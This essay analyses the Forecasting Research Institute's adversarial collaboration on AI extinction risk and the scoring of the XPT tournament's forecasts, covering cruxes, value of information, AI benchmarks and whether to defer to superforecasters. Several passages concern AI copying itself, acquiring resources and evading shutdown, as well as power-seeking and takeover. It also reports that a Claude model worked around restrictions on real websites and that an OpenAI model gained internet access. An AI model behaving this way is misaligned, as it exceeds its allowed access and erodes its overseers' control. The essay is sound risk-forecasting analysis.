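The skeptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move towards the concerned group's view. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

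Little of this apparent small win for the skeptics came from their arguments. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

People seldom switch sides in debates of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new experiments to discuss, whereas the people debating AI mostly had each other's comments and the news.

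The definition of catastrophe may have made the groups look further apart than they were. Ryan Greenblatt commented that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover would meet the definition, since AI systems in control might well keep some humans alive and run a booming economy. But the groups also differed widely when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median skeptic put the probability at 1% and the median concerned participant at 32%.

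Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

1. The groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, or hadn't understood them.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
4. They differed about how to reason, in ways that go beyond AI.

### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. For the concerned side, the skeptics cited the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment, the weakness of base rates as a guide to something unprecedented, and the incentives that push companies to hurry. They also cited instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The concerned participants gave much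 the same arguments for their own side. They also accurately described the skeptics' case, which was that extinction requires many steps, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for doom are mostly theoretical.

But the skeptics didn't list the important argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. In the comments on the institute's EA Forum summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), participant Alex Lawsen pointed out that this was the concerned group's first argument. It matters because it directly answers the skeptics' favourite argument, about the number of steps to extinction. At least one skeptic had heard it, since a concerned participant told that skeptic on a call that the future could go many ways and "very few of them leave humans alive". The skeptics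 may have left it out because they found it weak rather than because they had missed it.

Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three weren't. People on both sides could still feel misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the ignorance explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because they judged for themselves how well the two sets of arguments matched, and a person can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. A stricter test would have mixed the skeptics' summaries with ones by concerned participants and asked other AI safety researchers to tell them apart.

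Even so, it's unlikely that these skeptics gave low numbers mainly because nobody had explained the case for higher ones. They had spent about two working weeks on it with people its supporters had recommended. Anyone who still thinks they missed something should be able to say what it was.

### How to score a crux

To test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. They turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened.

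Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Their example is someone who puts catastrophe at 20%, and gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, the person's estimate will be 28%. If it doesn't, it will be 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation goes like this:

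1. Information gained if it happens: 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.0080
2. Information gained if it doesn't: 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) = 0.0027
3. Average, weighted by how likely each is: 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045
4. Information from an oracle who knows whether the catastrophe will happen: −0.2 × log 0.2 − 0.8 × log 0.8 = 0.217

The question is therefore worth about 2% as much as the oracle, even though it would move the person's estimate by several percentage points either way. Small percentages are normal on this scale. For at least half the people in each group, some question was worth 5% or more.

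Learning the answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing them closer to agreement, so the study also measured how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. There were 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. For 49 of them, the best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild".

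Rosenberg and colleagues use a pair with the aliases Blake and Yael as their typical case. Blake, a skeptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%.

| | Chance of the METR finding | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The geometric mean of their odds gives the finding a 22% chance. The expected gap once they know the answer is:

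0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 percentage points

So they can expect to narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. On the logarithmic scale the study used for its rankings, the reduction is 5.35%, the source of its headline figure of about 5%.

This average combines two very different outcomes. If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will hardly move. They'll only come closer if METR doesn't find them and Yael becomes less worried. The best crux in the study therefore doesn't bring the two sides together in the middle.

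The low figure also applies only to a single question, so events before 2030 might together close more than 5% of the gap. Nobody asked how participants would react if several surprising things happened together. A large expected change was also impossible for most skeptics. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise the estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Two people who knew of one question that would settle their disagreement would probably have disagreed less to begin with.

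Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Learning whether AI had pushed US economic growth above 4% a year, whether it had become a partisan issue, or whether the government required testing before release wouldn't have changed either group's median estimate. The questions that mattered mostly differed between the groups. Apart from one about economic growth by 2070, each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs.

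### What would worry the skeptics

Skeptics generally said that they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour rather than to reasons for expecting it. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe started at 0.1%, and here is what they thought they would say after various events:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance of it | Concerned group's chance of it | Skeptics' risk estimate if it happens |
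|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two disasters, the second bigger than the first | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 2% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% |
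| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.75% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% |

Even the most alarming event in the table would raise the median skeptic's estimate only to 1.3%, about one fifteenth of the concerned group's final 20%. That would still be a large increase from 0.1%.

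As of December 2026, one of these events has clearly happened. The Riemann hypothesis, which was on the list of problems, was proved with AI in November, though a panel of researchers still has to formally agree that AI supplied the key pieces. The skeptics had given this event twice the probability that the concerned group did, which counts against the view that they just underestimated the technology. But neither group had expected to learn much from it.

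It is less clear whether developers have shut down an AI system that seeks power. Under the question's definition, seeking power included getting around developers' restrictions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. The company responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an 11-day pause in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Neither company set out to disable or destroy a model for good, so on a strict reading the event hasn't happened, though a lenient judge might disagree.

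The METR finding would matter more, but METR has not made it. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. No AI is known to have swung an election by itself or caused disasters on the required scale. The two questions about superforecasters' opinions depend on surveys planned for 2030.

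Participants might not react to events exactly as they predicted. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. When the organisers asked again and recommended spending an hour on the question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's original estimate. One person answered 90% and another 6%. Presumably some were thinking of the danger such disasters would reveal, and others of the crackdown that would follow. Concerned participants had also said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several later lowered their estimates because politicians had started to take an interest.

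### Agreement over a thousand years

The skeptics expected AI to become highly capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, compared with a median of 88% in the concerned group.

The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI or its misuse. These are the median probabilities that at least one would happen in each period:

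| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row gives the study's most hopeful result, that skeptics put the chance of severe harm within a thousand years at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. (The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because medians needn't be consistent with each other.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this result its idea of the week, telling readers that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

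The agreement between the groups is real but fairly limited. Much of the probability the skeptics assign is to events after 2200, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over centuries. The groups also had different harms in mind. The skeptics put the chance that people misusing AI would cause a collapse in well-being before 2100 at 4%, while the concerned group put it at 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction, the figures were 0.02% and 12%. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades would still get very different advice from the two groups.

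The two groups disagreed most about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never". Greenblatt found the question hard to interpret, because it might include humans choosing to follow AI advisers that served them well, or slowly turning into artificial beings themselves. Josh Rosenberg, the study's first author, agreed that the question was highly imperfect. Different readings could explain some of the 405-year gap, but probably not most of it.

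Why would people who expect powerful AI by 2100 also expect humans to stay in charge for another 350 years? The skeptics gave several reasons:

- Some important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars.
- Machines find physical work harder than mental work, and power over the world requires both.
- AI may run out of useful training data. Two skeptics would reconsider if AI could learn from its senses as humans do.
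- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant 4%.

These are good reasons to expect a delay of decades but much less convincing reasons to expect one of centuries, since AI that could do 95% of mental work would presumably help design better robots and cheaper computers. Rosenberg and colleagues list the gap among the questions they hadn't answered.

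On the EA Forum, the commenter MaxRa felt inclined to discount the skeptics' bottom line after reading this list. Some of the points seemed unconvincing, and MaxRa suspected that the skeptics "haven't thought deeply enough about the argument". Another commenter, titotal, replied that the skeptics had spent 80 hours on it and had argued with people who disagreed, and added, "These are high quality arguments: you just disagree with them." MaxRa was entitled to find the reasons weak, but that isn't evidence that the skeptics hadn't thought about them. A skeptic who found AI safety researchers' arguments weak could use the same inference to dismiss all of those researchers.

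The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The skeptics' highest forecast was 11%, and the concerned group's lowest was 15%. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, because it would mean AI had become very powerful. Eight thought it would lower the risk, mostly because it would suggest that people had AI under control. The other four saw no effect.

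### How far to trust a long argument

The two groups differed on how much a theoretical solution to the alignment problem would reduce the risk. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 somebody would find a solution that works in principle, and that most people who had thought carefully about it would agree that it does. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic would stay at 0.1%.

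Skeptics tended to think the world is too complicated for theories about it to come true as written. Blake was "deeply suspicious" that carefully worked-out scenarios of doom would bear much relation to reality. Skeptics usually started from the fact that large changes take a long time and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants more often started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would live safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

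David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the 2022 tournament but not in this study, wanted to know whether the concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI. If they made an exception for AI, he thought, they might be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. The study covered only AI, so it couldn't show which was true.

Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, suggested a more innocent explanation, that the concerned group's arguments might be long because of the position they were defending and not because of taste. A skeptic can point out that nobody has ever built AGI, that no technology has ever killed everyone, and that no supply chain runs without people. Anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and that takes more steps. Sanders had made a long argument himself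 as a skeptic, in a ten-step essay with Ari Allyn-Feuer against transformative AGI by 2043.

Mathers thought Sanders was probably right, but that this didn't help the concerned side, because they would get no credit for defending a difficult position well, as they might in a sporting contest. He argued that most long, complicated arguments about the future turn out to be wrong, so people who care about the truth should usually avoid positions that need them. He made an exception for arguments that depend on scientific or mathematical knowledge that the audience lacks.

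He then went further, concluding from the study that an informal argument with many steps is probably much weaker than it seems to those who believe it if it fails to move a group of smart people who have good forecasting records, no particular reason to be biased, and many hours to think about it. He would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to even 1–2%. He wasn't asking anyone to accept that the risk was one in a thousand, and he agreed that the case for trusting that number was not very strong.

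Lawsen had two objections. The superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and several of the concerned participants had records as good or better. He expected the skeptics as a group to do only slightly better than the concerned participants on such questions over the next two years. More importantly, the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they thought the risk was low, so failing to convince them was much weaker evidence against the concerned participants' argument than failing to convince people picked at random would have been.

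Mathers conceded that he had "slightly overstated the point" and restated it using both studies. The tournament's superforecasters hadn't been chosen for their views on AI, and they hadn't become more worried after discussing it. People objected that the discussion had been too short and had involved the wrong experts. In the later study, a more skeptical group had spent far longer with better experts and hadn't become more worried either. He concluded that ordinary superforecasters wouldn't have become more worried in those better conditions, and that no amount of argument would raise their median far above 0.75%.

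This version is better, but it still involves a guess, because nobody has put typical superforecasters through the longer debate. The guess is more reasonable than Lawsen's objection suggests. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave 0.38%, so more than half would have met the cut-off of below 1%. However, the cut-off excluded those at 2% or 5%, who might have been the easiest to persuade. The ceiling of 0.75% also looks a bit low, since Good Judgment's superforecasters had gone from 0.3% to 1% after discussing Carlsmith's argument, though on a different question.

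Sanders agreed with Mathers that the skeptics' lack of movement was still some evidence against the concerned group's arguments. The skeptics could easily have found holes in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points, but they didn't. By the same standard, the skeptics' failure to convince most of the concerned group counted against their own arguments, since that group was intelligent and several of its members had excellent forecasting records. Mathers would be justified in counting one failure and not the other only if the concerned group was more biased.

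### Motives, temperament and starting points

Mathers allowed that superforecasters might have some bias, but thought AI safety researchers had much more reason to be biased. If the researchers are right, he argued, they are among the most important people in history, and stories about the end of the world have always given people a sense of meaning. A superforecaster who decides that the risk is really 2% has little to lose.

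He may be right about people's ordinary lives, but in the study the skeptics also had a side to defend. The organisers recruited them as skeptics and had them argue against a named opposing group for eight weeks, and changing one's mind in that setting can feel like losing. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible explanation for why the groups didn't converge, but their study wasn't designed to detect it in either group.

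Temperament may also explain the disagreement. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests that they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. A commenter called ramekin thought that openness to strange ideas, combined with a general sense that the world is dangerous, could explain why the estimates for 2100 differed so much and why eight weeks of argument didn't shift them. The two groups also disagreed a good deal about the years up to 2030 (1% versus 25% on the METR finding, for example), though ramekin thought they had broadly agreed. No one gave the participants a personality test, and a test couldn't show who was right about AI, because anxious people can be worried about real dangers.

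But two honest groups could also have ended up this far apart. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 20%, and they agree that a new piece of evidence triples the odds of catastrophe. The first goes up to 0.3% and the second to 43%, so they disagree by more percentage points than before even though they interpreted the evidence the same way. To converge, they would have to agree on a sensible starting point, which depends on whether AI is more like earlier technologies or the arrival of a new species. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper that analyses debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly traces the split over existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect.

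The disagreement may matter less for policy than for forecasting. Several skeptics objected to the idea that they weren't concerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Mathers believed that even a solid estimate of one in a thousand would justify spending a small share of the world's income on prevention, and that AI safety was getting very little funding.

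## How the tournament's short-term forecasts scored

Almost none of the questions about AI had answers when the tournament closed in 2022, or when the skeptics and the concerned group debated the following year. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The organisers count 172 questions in total, presumably because many of the original 59 covered several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores, which partly support each side.

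### Four surprises about AI

AI improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. Here are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems for school pupils) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
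| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts averaged 24.6%. The Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, surprised both groups most.

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance still happen one time in ten, so a single result like this would prove little, but four together look much worse. If the questions were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give this set of results about one chance in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' would give about one in 500. The results would then be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters'.

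But the questions are closely related. Three are about tests of language models, two are about mathematics, and developers raised all four results in much the same way, with more computing power and better training. A forecaster who underestimated how much money companies would spend on AI would have got all four wrong for that one reason. The formula for correlated estimates gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

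1. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones.
2. The typical ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' figures is 65^(1/4) = 2.8.
3. The evidence then favours the experts by 2.8^1.6, or about 5 to 1.

If the four benchmarks were one question asked four times, the ratio would be less than 3 to 1. That is still a good reason to prefer the experts on how fast AI improves, but a much weaker one than 65 to 1. Karger and colleagues had recommended choosing early warning signs that are strongly linked to the long-run danger and only weakly linked to each other. The four benchmarks don't meet the second condition, and it's debatable whether they meet the first.

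The groups' forecasts about the inputs to AI had gone wrong earlier. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the price of computing power had already fallen outside the tournament's 90% range, and the forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was also wrong. Scott Alexander noted that the median superforecaster had expected that run to cost $35 million and the median expert $65 million, whereas GPT-4 seemed to have cost about $60 million. A commenter who passed this on added the fair warning that early results tend to make people with low forecasts look worse, because a low forecast fails as soon as it is exceeded, while a high one can't be proved wrong until the deadline.

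People can predict AI benchmark scores quite well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a separate survey and found that the median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, respondents expected a top score of 40% and the best system got 40.7%. Their forecasts were about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench. These respondents had seen much more recent AI systems than the tournament's participants had, and they were forecasting less far ahead. Even so, none of the errors that Epoch AI discusses was a large overestimate.

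### Hydrogen, carbon capture and simple rules

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

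The superforecasters expected less technological progress than the experts in both fields. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, though they still expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. Some of their error on AI may therefore come from a general habit of doubting people who are excited about a technology, rather than from ignorance of AI. That habit often serves forecasters well, but it would make their AI forecasts worse if AI is an exception.

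Errors on the 38 questions are in different units, such as dollars per kilogram and exam scores, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares participants using standard deviations. These measure how far someone's accuracy is from the typical participant's, relative to how much participants usually differ. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. On a normal curve, that is the difference between the 50th and the 57th percentile. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own subject were almost equally accurate.

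A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile. Both kinds of participant clearly had some skill that most people lack. Yet individually, neither kind could beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

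This limits what the scores can show about forecasts of extinction. The no-change rule gives human extinction a probability of zero in every period. It would score perfectly on that question every year until extinction happened, so its success on the 38 questions is no reason to trust it about AI catastrophe. The same is true of a forecaster who did well by staying close to the rule.

The participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which on a normal curve would lift someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The tournament's extinction estimates are medians too, so they deserve more trust than a single participant's guess. But a median only removes errors that point in different directions, so when most people in a group underestimate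 AI, as the superforecasters did, their median will also be too low.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant.

This is the most important result of the analysis because each side had reason to expect a different one. The most accurate people should have been less worried if low estimates of extinction came from better judgment, and more worried if those estimates came from a poor understanding of where the world was heading. The scores give almost no help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

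The result is better evidence against a strong relationship between accuracy and beliefs about risk than against a weak one. In a sample of 169 people, chance will often produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a real link of that size could easily go unnoticed. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of each person's skill, which would make any real link look weaker.

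Another possible test of the forecasts is to wait and see whether humanity survives. Suppose one forecaster gave extinction a 0.4% chance by 2100 and another gave it 3%, each with the risk spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022.

1. The risk over the first four years is 0.4% × 4/78 = 0.02% for one and 3% × 4/78 = 0.15% for the other.
2. They therefore gave survival until now a 99.98% and a 99.85% chance.
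3. Dividing one by the other gives 1.0013.

Someone who considered the two forecasters equally credible in 2022 would now see a 50.03% chance that the lower one has the better estimate. If humanity survives until 2100, that figure would rise to only 50.7%, because the ratio of the survival probabilities they gave is 99.6 / 97 = 1.027. Humanity would have to survive more than a hundred separate dangers of this kind before the lower forecaster became 20 times as credible as the other.

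In reality, survival so far is even less informative about the tournament's two groups, because both put most of the danger after 2030. It does count against people who expected disaster very soon. Someone who said in 2022 that extinction had a 50% chance of happening within four years should have lost about half their credibility relative to both groups.

### From elections next year to extinction this century

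The usual case for trusting the superforecasters on AI rests on their calibration, which has held up over hundreds of questions, and doesn't depend on these 38. Most people who give an 80% chance of doom, or 30%, have no such record. On this view, an estimate should count for more when it comes from someone who has proved good at assigning probabilities.

The argument's first step is sound. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), which used data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait. But the argument supports the 0.38% figure only if that skill carries over to a technical subject, very small probabilities, periods of decades, and an event that has never happened.

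There is little evidence on how well forecasting skill carries over to a new subject. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled generalists with specialists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also corrects the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure came from the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts, so it doesn't show how much better the superforecasters themselves were. The 2025 scores are consistent with the review's findings. They are a reason to prefer a superforecaster's opinion to that of a random educated person, but specialists scored just as well, and they make up most of the people who disagree with superforecasters about AI.

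Researchers could fill the gap in evidence about how accurately forecasters estimate small probabilities. Suppose forecasters gave 0.4% to each of 200 unrelated events that would resolve within a year. If 0.4% is accurate, there is a 45% chance that none of the events happens (0.996²⁰⁰). If the true probability is 3%, that chance is only 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). A few hundred questions would therefore reveal forecasters who say 0.4% when they should say 3%. Failing this test would be a strong reason to ignore the difference between the tournament's two extinction estimates, though passing it wouldn't show that the forecasters were right about AI.

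The best evidence on forecasts spanning decades is still the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation, and not just because they sounded the alarm more often. When they said a country was more likely than not to get the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, and they also missed fewer of the countries that did get it. Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time on national borders as on proliferation. So accuracy can last for 25 years on some subjects and fade quickly on others, and nobody knows which kind of subject AI catastrophe is.

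The study also has a close parallel to the puzzle about extinction. In 1997 the participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There has been no nuclear war, so the experts have the better scores for the first 25 years. But the two groups practically agree on the risk over a century, so that success doesn't help improve the forecast for 2097. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more skilled can't reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097. Likewise, in the tournament, knowing who was more accurate in the short run doesn't point to a lower or higher extinction estimate.

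They then imagined that a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts would have scored worse because they had been more dismissive of the risk. Under logarithmic scoring, their penalty would have been 3.21, against 2.63. A sudden disaster will always hurt the reputation of whichever group had given it the lower probability. People who have been rewarded for years for expecting calm might be excellent forecasters or might have been lucky to live in a calm period, and their record would look the same either way.

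Karger and colleagues thought that forecasting could still be useful even if accuracy quickly falls to the level of chance as forecasts reach further ahead. They expected the most valuable forecasters in such tournaments to be people who quickly change their minds about the next one to five years, giving governments time to adjust, rather than people who see far ahead. This is a good reason to ask superforecasters which warning signs to expect by 2030, but a much weaker reason to trust their figure for 2100.

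### Whether being wrong about speed means being wrong about danger

An AI that arrives sooner leaves less time to prepare for it and more time for it to cause harm before 2100. The superforecasters' estimate should therefore rise somewhat, now that AI has advanced faster than they expected. The survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts put it at 6% and 7%.

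The superforecasters thus added two percentage points for the extra century. If that risk is spread evenly, bringing AGI forward by 30 years would move about 0.6 points of it before 2100, raising the risk by then to 1.6%. That is four times their original 0.38%, but only about a quarter of the experts' 6%. The superforecasters could therefore accept that they had badly misjudged the speed of AI progress and still think the danger fairly small.

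Good Judgment's superforecasters and the skeptics in the 2023 debate also expected powerful AI this century but gave low estimates of the risk.

The reason someone was wrong about speed still matters. If a forecaster underestimated how much companies would spend on computing power, that mistake is little evidence about whether AI systems would try to take control. But some people gave low probabilities to everything about AI because they expected the future to look much like the past. The benchmark results are evidence against that assumption, so these people should reconsider both the assumption and the low estimate of extinction they based on it. The tournament's scores don't show how many superforecasters were in each group.

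### Deferring to superforecasters after the scores

The Forecasting Research Institute announced the results on the EA Forum on 2 September 2025, where the post got 41 points and one comment. The wider debate about whether to defer to superforecasters has been more active, and people in it now routinely cite the superforecasters' record on AI benchmarks.

The critic who had wanted superforecasters' views on AI to count for almost nothing said you might defer to people who have a good record in exactly the right subject, who belong to a field like mathematics where people who are wrong get found out, who keep making arguments that change your mind, or who are honest and much more intelligent than you. The critic thought superforecasters met none of these conditions for AI and "consistently massively under-estimate AI progress on benchmarks". The critic admitted not knowing of any systematic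 forecasts they had made of AI's real-world effects, such as companies' revenue, but doubted that superforecasters would have done well.

Someone more inclined to defer to superforecasters accepted that the benchmarks counted against them, but asked by how much. This person would start from superforecasters' opinions and move towards those of people who have done better on AI, but thought that a few successes on one kind of question didn't justify large changes on every other kind. Forecasting AI risk also requires judgments about regulation and how quickly people adopt new technology, and no one has a proven record in all of these. This is the better reading of the results. The scores are good reason to listen first to AI experts about when AI will pass some test, but they barely favour either group on whether a dangerous system would lead to human extinction.

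Others thought the results confirmed that superforecasters don't understand the subject. A former Metaculus employee had often asked skilled forecasters about AI and found "~zero awareness" of the arguments for why it might be transformative or an existential risk, and no interest in them. When someone suggested that the forecasters might simply disagree, the former employee replied that disagreeing would mean they had understood the arguments and had counterarguments, and that the conversations hadn't been like that. A professional forecaster with a record comparable to a superforecaster's endorsed this account.

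That is a firsthand account, and it probably describes many professional forecasters who have never needed to study AI risk. It doesn't fit the skeptics in the 2023 debate well, since they could state most of the other side's case. Whether it is a reason to dismiss a particular low estimate depends on which kind of forecaster gave it.

Another commenter thought effective altruists overrated superforecasters because "they're not magic", and guessed that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety would qualify as superforecasters if they bothered to make enough forecasts. The commenter described a range of questions from geopolitics, where generalists do well, to choosing the best chess move, where nobody would prefer a superforecaster to a grandmaster. Long-term forecasts about AI could fall almost anywhere in that range.

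One EA Forum commenter called the tournament's low extinction estimate "ludicrous" and worried that the institute's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse, but gave no evidence that it had. Someone from the institute replied that its work in this area had mostly been about the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks, on which superforecasters and experts had so far tended to agree. If so, the dispute over extinction has little bearing on that advice.

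A few people distrust the superforecasters for the opposite reason, that they seem to overestimate risk. One commenter estimated the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war to be about 600,000 times lower than the superforecasters did, and argued that if they were that wrong about nuclear war, there was little reason to trust them about AI.

In the LessWrong discussion *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable*, a commenter suggested deferring to forecasters less on long-term questions "while still giving their views some weight". The commenter argued that ignoring those views would make sense only if forecasting practice made people worse at such questions, which seemed implausible. This is roughly right, because if practice made no difference over long periods, superforecasters would lose the extra weight their record was supposed to give them but would still deserve as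 much weight as any other intelligent people who had thought about the problem.

### What is left for 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

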